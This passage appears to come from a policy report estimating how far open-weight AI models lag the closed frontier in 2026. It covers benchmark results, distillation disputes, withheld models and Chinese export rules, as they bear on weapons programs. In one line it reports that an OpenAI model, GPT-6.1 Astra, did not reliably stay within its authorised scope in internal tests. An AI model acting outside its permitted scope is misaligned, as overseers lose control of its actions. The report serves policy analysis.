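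Evidently, the Malian agency found a local model good enough for routine work on secret data and the frontier developer's model more useful for building the system. Writing a dossier from phone records is much easier than biological research, so this doesn't show that a local model would satisfy a weapons scientist. But the case does show that a ban can come too late, as does that of a group of weapons engineers in Yemen, who used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had also built simulation tools that work offline without Claude.

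A program that divides its work in this way is delayed less by losing the frontier model than the earlier formula implies. The hypothetical 60-month program, with 24 months of AI-addressable work, takes 52 months with only an open-weight model and 48 months with a frontier model for all of that work. If it keeps 8 of the 24 addressable months away from the frontier model because the work is too secret or the model would refuse to do it, the open-weight model cuts those 8 months to about 5.3, and the frontier model cuts the other 16 to 8. With the 36 months that neither can shorten, the program takes about 49.3 months. Losing the frontier model would therefore delay it by about 2.7 months instead of 4. The delay would be even shorter if the loss came halfway through, when the program had already used the frontier model for much of its planning and software.

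The calculation gives every month of addressable work equal weight. If the secret work is also the hardest, a program that has to keep that work offline can't use the frontier model where it would help most. For such a program, the quality of the best open-weight model matters more than access to a closed one.

### What Los Alamos chose

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where the United States developed the first atomic bomb, had a much freer choice than any of these users. It works on nuclear weapons, not biological ones. It has skilled scientists, secret data and some of the world's fastest computers, so it could have run any open-weight model, but it chose a closed one. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced an agreement to install one of the company's o-series models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. These are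 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

In May 2025 OpenAI's representatives, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the model o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network, and that scientists from the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, could also use it. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. The head of the agency that oversees the laboratories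 also mentioned analysing diagnostic data and improving the design of experiments.

This is a better-controlled comparison between models than anything in Anthropic's report. Venado could have run an open-weight model on the same chips at the same secure site, so neither secrecy nor hardware cost favored one kind of model over the other. The laboratory still made a considerable effort to get OpenAI's model, which suggests that its scientists or their superiors expected it to be better.

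There were other reasons, though. The national laboratories already regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, and Los Alamos National Laboratory presents the agreement as a partnership between government and industry that will help the United States keep its lead in AI. Using an open-weight model doesn't bring a partnership of this kind. Some of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, and an American weapons laboratory would be reluctant to rely on them however good the models were.

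Los Alamos's experience after the delivery gives more support to the view that open-weight models are enough. Demand was overwhelming from the start, and Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model. A model on an isolated machine does not change until somebody carries in a replacement. If the laboratory was still using o3 when Keating visited, its weapons scientists had come to depend on a model that was well over half a year old. A laboratory that downloads an open-weight model similarly has a model somewhat behind the frontier that it can use on its most secret data.

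This may not apply as well to a biological program. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests up to 1992 and none since, so its weapons scientists have a great deal of test data and rely on simulation to check whether the weapons still work. AI can probably help with a larger part of their work than it could in a program that depends on living organisms and laboratory tests. Moving Venado to the classified network also cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using it, and the laboratory planned two more supercomputers partly for that reason.

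### Military users of open-weight models

No American company would knowingly make the same arrangement with the armed forces of China or Russia. Those forces can download open-weight models, use domestic services, train their own models or get covert access to foreign ones. Özcan and colleagues mention an alleged case of the first option, the use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes. If the allegation is true, somebody in or near the Chinese military thought the models worth using even though the licence forbade it. But this would be weak evidence that open-weight models suffice, because people who can't openly get a frontier model may settle for something worse.

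Anthropic describes some military and police users who chose Chinese services, or thought they had. A user probably affiliated with the PLA asked what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi to analyse footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. An IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry used DeepSeek, as did engineers building a system for a Chinese municipal police force. Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish open-weight models, but these users sent their requests to the companies' servers instead of running the models themselves. They were evidently willing to trust a Chinese company with sensitive data, and perhaps found that easier than setting up their own machines.

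Anthropic, however, says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed these requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. This is an accusation by a competitor, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that Beijing has rejected related charges from US intelligence. If the accusation is true, these users' satisfaction with Kimi or DeepSeek is not evidence that open-weight models were good enough for them, because they were using a closed American model.

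The opposite deception also occurs. Anthropic found a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who sold cheap access to Claude but gave their customers a different model. Buyers of such a service want Claude, or at least its name, but their continued use of the service would not show that they need Claude's capabilities. If customers don't notice the switch in either kind of deception, the difference between the models may not matter much for their work. Or they may have had nothing to compare the answers with, in which case their choice of model was not much of a judgement about quality.

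## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Which models people choose, or think they have chosen, is a poor guide to how good the models are. Giving models the same tests compares them more directly, and several groups have used the results to estimate how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Most of their estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months, though a few are close to zero and others approach ten. Much of the disagreement comes from how they count the months and which tests they use.

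### Lags and score gaps

Suppose the best closed model's score on a test rises from 60 points to 66 on 1 April and to 75 on 1 July. An open-weight model released on 1 July scores 66. The score gap that day is 75 − 66 = 9 points, and the lag is three months, because a closed model reached 66 on 1 April. If the July closed model had scored only 67, the score gap would have been one point, but the lag would still have been three months.

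An open-weight model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out. If a model is three months behind when it is released at the start of July, and no better open-weight model appears before October, it will be six months behind by the end of September. The best open-weight model will then have been 4.5 months behind on average over those three months. Estimates of the lag at release therefore tend to be shorter than averages over a whole period.

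Both kinds of estimate measure past lags. In July, nobody can know when an open-weight model will reach 75 points. It might take another three months, or much longer if July's closed model depends on a method that others find hard to copy.

### The average on Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it calculated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and reported the lag as three months. The average gap in ECI score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, but for some weeks in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B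 was level with the best closed model.

In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May and found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months. The average score gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The best closed score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so an 8-point gap should correspond to a lag of 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months. The lag Epoch reports is shorter because of how it decides that an open-weight model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every score each time. If the open-weight model beats an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. An open-weight model can therefore have a lower score and still count as equal, as long as the closed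 model's advantage could plausibly be noise.

When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 months that the score gap implies. The allowance for noise therefore explains almost all of the discrepancy. Four months is the better estimate of how long the frontier has been clearly ahead, while six months better reflects how old a frontier model must be before the best open-weight model beats it.

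It is less clear that the lag has grown since 2025. Four months is well inside the earlier interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. The first estimate measured how long open-weight models took to match a closed model's score. For each day in the period, the second takes the best open-weight model and counts back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. In the invented example, ignoring noise, the first method gives a lag of three months. The second gives almost no lag on 1 July, because the best closed model on 30 June also scored 66, but it gives three months by the end of September.

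Epoch warns that it may be understating the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their most capable closed models. Unreleased models matter less for a weapons program that hopes to reach a frontier model through an intermediary, since a reseller can't sell access to them, but they would matter for a state that could steal one.

### Estimates from different fields

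Cybersecurity has the most detailed evidence, partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it. On simulated attacks that take many steps, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the result on simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests.

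These lags of four to seven months are shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. It also says the results don't carry over to other capabilities, which is a reason not to use them to estimate the lag in biology.

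The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models in several fields and combines the results with a method from educational testing, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θi, each task j has a difficulty δj, and the probability that the model solves the task is

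pij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj))

A statistical fit then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the results. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released a week earlier, was about as able as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On CAISI's published scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 1260, so their odds differ by a factor of about 14. If GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 39% chance.

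Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. Overall, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6. AISI found the same on its short cybersecurity tasks. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, which is nearly the same as comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

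Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) estimates that, in cybersecurity alone, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is where the closed frontier was six to seven months earlier. This is near the top of AISI's range, but Epoch and AISI used different tests and models, so it doesn't show that open-weight models have fallen further behind since July. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. For a program that has to run the model on its own machines, the lag should be measured from the date the weights were released.

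Cybersecurity also provides the best example of a large score gap for which nobody has measured the time lag. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was about to become the most capable open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on 20.

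The assessment doesn't give the lag in months, and its overall score for Kimi K3 is uncertain because it comes from one benchmark. The lag could still be short. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has observed. An open-weight model released in July that matched the frontier just before those jumps would be only a few months behind but much weaker.

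By another measure, Kimi K3 had almost caught up with the frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking. In the same month, then, the model was roughly level with the frontier in one kind of work and far behind in another. The results most relevant to a weapons program are those for work like its own, and scientific research has little in common with designing web pages.

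In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into eras, each beginning when a closed model introduced a new kind of capability. They measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it 8.5 months later. Claude Opus 4.5 began the era of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and Kimi K2.6 overtook it 4.8 months later.

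They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. That is a lot to infer from so few cases, and the latest case depends on a judgement about which model came first. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 because experts considered it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. If they had counted from GPT-5.2, open-weight models would have taken six months to catch up, and the time would have fallen by less than a third. The measure also stops when an open-weight model matches the first model of an era, and by then closed developers have usually released better ones. It therefore shows how fast a new capability spreads, not how far open-weight models are behind the current frontier.

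The table gives the main estimates for models released in 2026. Epoch's general figure is an average over several months, and the others are for particular models.

| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many fields | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 if it must score higher |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including science | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
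| CAISI, July 2026 | Several fields, including science | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Work with tools | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
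| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why private tests show a longer lag

Model developers can read the questions on public benchmarks, but the owners of private benchmarks keep theirs secret. An informal analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

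CAISI found an even larger discrepancy for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of them private, it was about eight months behind. In software engineering, too, the model trailed by more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, they scored 44% and 60%.

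The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train towards the public tests. A developer can do this without cheating, by training its model on tasks that closely resemble those in a well-known benchmark, which raises the model's score by more than its general ability. Closed developers do this too, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do it more aggressively. They may have more reason to, since a good score is one of the few ways a less well-known company can attract users. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their combined benchmarks. They attribute this partly to the software around Claude and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect proxy for real work.

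Developers can also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its own report, while CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results. This selection may account for some of the difference between two months and eight, even if DeepSeek never trained towards a test.

Faulty hosting might make open-weight models look worse than they are. Evaluators with private tests often don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they use another company that hosts the model. If that company sets the model up badly, scores fall, mainly on private tests. Even small details of the setup can affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose.

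But hosting can't explain much of CAISI's result. CAISI downloaded the weights of both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on cloud servers under its own control. To check for mistakes, it repeated tests that the developers had reported and got the same scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro still came out eight months behind. The repeated tests consist of separate questions, so they might miss faults that appear only when a model works with tools for a long time. A fault large enough to account for six months would be surprising, though.

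Many private tests are also newer and harder than the public ones. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program in another programming language, which is probably a longer job than fixing a single fault, as in SWE-Bench Verified. On several public tests, the best models now get almost everything right, so the scores can't reveal a frontier model's lead. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition. CAISI's test of difficult hacking problems is also public, but it shows a wide gap, with 71% for GPT-5.5 and about 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difficulty and length of the tasks must therefore explain part of the discrepancy, whether or not any model had already seen the public questions.

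Comparisons may also be biased in favour of closed models. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to someone else's server, which makes a private test slightly less private each time. CAISI's comparison includes a set of reasoning puzzles that its owner calls "semi-private" for this sort of reason. Nobody has shown that a developer trained on questions it received this way.

Training towards public tests and choosing which results to publish probably explain more of the difference than faulty hosting does. The longer lag is therefore the better guide for a weapons program, because the program's problems do not appear in any public benchmark. A model trained towards public tests loses that advantage on unfamiliar problems, which make up most of unpublished research.

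### Biology and chemistry

Evaluators have published much less about how far open-weight models lag in biology and chemistry. CAISI's general comparison includes two science benchmarks, and the models have similar scores on both. The table below gives the scores and their standard errors.

| Model | FrontierScience | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 74.5% ± 3.1 | 91.4% ± 2.0 |
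| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 73.5% ± 3.1 | 90.4% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 79.5% ± 2.9 | 90.9% ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 79.0% ± 2.9 | 95.5% ± 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 83.0% ± 2.7 | 92.9% ± 1.8 |

On FrontierScience, GPT-5.5 scores 4.5 points higher than GLM-5.2. The standard error of that difference is about 4.2 points, so chance could easily account for it. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8. Taken literally, these results would mean that open-weight models are barely behind the frontier in science.

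The benchmarks CAISI used, GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience, are too easy and too narrow to separate the best models. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, and the best models answer more than nine in ten correctly. FrontierScience includes open-ended research problems, but CAISI used only its short-answer problems from science olympiads, which are competitions for school pupils. Both benchmarks mix biology and chemistry with physics. A model can do well on them and still be poor at designing an experiment or working out why one failed, skills that experts would value more.

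Only one evaluation, by the non-profit SaferAI, compares an open-weight model with the frontier on biology tasks, and the available account of it is third-hand. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a TechCrunch report that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology. The article gives neither the number of months nor a separate result for biology. SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused too many requests.

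Refusals of this kind are a problem for any comparison in dangerous fields. A closed model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly, so the open-weight model appears closer to it than it is. CAISI reduced this problem in its capability tests by using versions of the closed models without their developers' external filters. It also found that GLM-5.2 answered more of a set of sensitive biological questions than American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI designed that test to measure willingness to answer and did not check whether the answers were correct.

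AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The report also estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, but this figure comes from external data on general capability. If the same lag holds in biology, open-weight models would pass AISI's milestones less than a year after closed ones. AISI hasn't published the comparison of open and closed models in biology that would confirm this.

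The RAND team considers open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier ones. This could mean that the lag in biology is a few months or less, or that the tests were too easy to show a difference. The evidence doesn't yet show which. For now, it is reasonable to assume that the lag in biology and chemistry is about the same as in other areas, with more uncertainty in both directions.

### Which figure to use

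A fair estimate is that open-weight models in 2026 trail the frontier by four to eight months in general capability. The four-month figure comes from counting open-weight models as equal when the difference might be noise, and the eight-month figure comes from an evaluator that ran the models itself and included private tests. Epoch's stricter average of six months is the best single figure for how far behind the frontier the best downloadable model is on a typical day.

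The upper half of the range is more realistic for a weapons program's scientists because they work on unpublished problems. The informal comparison of private tests would extend the range to ten months. For cybersecurity, the evidence supports a lag of four to seven months. The near-zero lag on Arena's rankings is of little use for estimating help with research, though it may be relevant to a company that wants a chatbot or a website.

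A government that withholds a frontier model will want to know how soon an open-weight model will match it. Past lags are the natural starting point for that forecast, but they can mislead just after a big advance. AISI says its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in cybersecurity.

None of these lags translates directly into an open share. If frontier models improved only slightly at biology over the last six months, an open-weight model six months behind gives an expert almost as much help as the best closed one. But if a model released during those months learned to do something that experts badly needed, the open share could be low even though the lag is the same. The score gap is more informative if the test resembles the expert's work, but no published biology or chemistry test yet does that well enough for both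 open-weight and closed models.

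## What could widen or close the lag?

The lag of four to eight months would probably be longer if open developers couldn't build on published methods, train more cheaply and, if their American rivals are right, learn from the closed models' answers. Closed developers still have far more computing power and keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Open developers can shorten the lag only if they keep releasing their models' weights.

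### Computing power

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips carry out. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 by 20 October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed model that the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 25 times the largest Chinese figure, though it labels the estimate speculative.

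To see what lag such a disadvantage should cause, suppose that a model's capability depends on effective compute, meaning the FLOP used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor G each year, a developer with R times less of it trails by

lag = 12 × log R / log G months

If G is 10, a figure chosen only for illustration, a fourfold disadvantage causes a lag of about 7 months and a 25-fold disadvantage causes a lag of about 17 months. The lag stays the same as long as R does, so a rich competitor extends its lead only if its advantage keeps growing.

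The gap between open and closed models has held at about six months, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, writes that many people would have expected the gap to widen, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly more resources than their open competitors. He suggests that it may have held steady because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute.

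Chinese developers' disadvantage in chips may also be smaller than it looks. The White House says Moonshot obtained servers with Nvidia GB300 chips, which American export controls bar from China, and used more of them in Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. If that is true, stricter enforcement could widen the lag.

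### Cheaper training and published methods

Open developers get a lot out of the compute they have. In Epoch AI's data, a DeepSeek model from May 2025 scored about the same as the three-months-older Claude 3.7 Sonnet with roughly an eighth of the training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, with less than an eightieth of the compute if the speculative compute figure is right.

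Falling costs don't shorten the lag by themselves, because closed developers benefit from them too. If everyone can train a given model for a tenth of the price, the richer company trains a larger one. But falling costs also bring any fixed level of capability within reach of more developers, which makes it more likely that one of them will publish its weights. The lag shrinks only if open developers improve their efficiency faster than closed ones do. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot raised computing efficiency by 250% for Kimi K3 despite limited hardware, but the figure is the company's own and Xinhua is a state news agency.

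Some of this efficiency comes from sharing. Moonshot published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure along with K3's weights, so other developers don't have to work these out themselves. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from building on each other's work, whereas in Silicon Valley technical secrets spread mainly when people talk to their friends after work. Nobody has measured how many months this sharing saves. A follower also uses less compute on failed experiments. Figures for training compute leave those experiments out, so they understate the compute the first developer needed to reach a given level.

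### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Learning from these worked examples usually takes much less compute than developing the same ability independently. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

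In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures in its September report are much larger. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, as well as 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July and 3.4 million to Z.ai in 17 days. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

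China's commerce ministry rejected earlier American accusations of this kind as having no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the charges an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well. Alibaba had not answered Chen and Zhang's request for comment.

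Anthropic can count the requests that reach its own servers, so its totals deserve some trust, but outsiders can't check its claims about who sent them. How much the exchanges helped the student models is much less certain. The public evidence can be thin, as it is for Kimi K3. The White House says that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to make K3, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. But a model could also pick up that habit from Claude's text already on the internet. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the charge and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support the White House's claim about Fable, since it describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly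 to the older Opus models.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many months distillation takes off the lag. Lambert guesses that it accounts for a large part of the catching up, but expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but gives no figures. Developers can't distill a closed model until it is available, so distillation alone can bring an open-weight model close to a released closed model but not past it.

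Anthropic reports that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological capabilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little biology, because the student picks up general reasoning. If so, a closed model can refuse every sensitive biology question and a student trained on its other answers can still gain much of the ability to answer those questions, without the safeguards.

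### Models that closed developers hold back

Closed developers do not release everything they build. A June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos. The US government later eased its controls on Fable, but Mythos was still restricted to selected American organisations in July, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Axios reported in September that OpenAI had limited the full cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

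Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones that the public can use. The lag behind the best existing model can be longer. For any level of capability,

lag behind existing models = lag behind released models + time the closed developer kept that level to itself

If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in October, the lag is six months counted from the release but nine months counted from completion. If the company never releases the model, only the nine-month lag applies.

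Withholding a model from the public can also slow down open-weight developers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, and it can meanwhile use both for its own research. But withholding a model gives limited protection if other strong models remain available. Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities and gave up when safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

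### Pauses at closed laboratories

A pause in frontier training gives open developers time to catch up, but the lag doesn't shrink at once. Suppose frontier and open-weight models both gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index, and open-weight models trail by six months, or 7.5 points. If the frontier stops for two months, the score gap falls to 5 points by the end of the pause. The measured lag remains six months, because open-weight models are still passing levels that closed models reached before the pause. Four months after the pause ends, they reach the level at which the frontier stopped, and the lag drops to four months.

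The pauses of 2026 were probably too short or too partial to have this much effect. OpenAI announced in August that it had interrupted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of the lag. It announced a broader pause in late September, but other companies continued, and by December Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2. A pause at one company stops the frontier from advancing only if no competitor is close behind. It may also slow open developers if they were learning from that company's new models. Shelving a finished model shortens the lag behind released models but not the lag behind all existing models, including unreleased ones.

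### Whether open developers keep publishing

Meta used to publish most of the leading open-weight models, but Epoch AI's data list its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's servers. In August, Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. The best open-weight models now come from China, where companies have made different choices.

Moonshot has published the most capable Chinese open-weight models, releasing the weights of K3 on 27 July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. DeepSeek published V4 in April. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that shortly before V4's release, Alibaba had kept its best model closed for the first time, apparently for business reasons. In July, however, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

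Z.ai has become more cautious about releasing weights. It delayed those of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and in November it launched GLM-5.4 without releasing the weights. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Z.ai promises to publish them once it has strengthened the model's safety, but has given no date. Xataka suspects that the company also wants customers to pay. Each month of delay adds a month to this model's lag, even if Z.ai's engineers are no further behind their American competitors. The delay might not affect a Chinese state program, because the government could ask Z.ai for the weights.

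The shortage of computing power that holds Chinese models back also gives their developers a reason to keep publishing the weights. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, and it can spread much further than Moonshot's capacity would allow (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). A company with enough chips to serve every customer would have less reason to publish.

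The Chinese government could override these choices. On 16 October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the weights and other core technology of any model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models above the size threshold, including Kimi K3, but expects several other companies' next releases to exceed it. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The top-ten criterion could also cover smaller models.

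The draft also contains large exceptions. Technology that is already public would need no licence, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. For later open-source work, a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licensing, which would let exports go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns that these concessions are not yet in force, while a duty to register exports, including the licensing of weights to users abroad, took effect immediately. It is unclear whether posting weights online requires registration, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the scope of registration as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine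 And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the new controls a proposal on 3 December.

Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can stop the release of open models, but is not doing so now. That seems right, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro almost three weeks after registration became compulsory. The United States has come close to a similar rule only once, with a January 2025 export control that used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The government withdrew it that May.

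If Chinese companies did stop publishing model weights, others would continue. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, tracks the age of the closed model that each open-weight model matches on the day its weights are released. According to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the figure was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 95 for Kimi K3, both Chinese models, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. On this evidence, losing the Chinese models would lengthen the lag by a few months at first. The lag could grow further if American companies then faced less competition.

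### A constant lag does not hold open models still

A steady lag can sound reassuring, as if it kept open-weight models at a safe level. In fact they improve as fast as the frontier does. If F(t) is the level of the best closed model at time t and the lag is L, the level of the best open-weight model is

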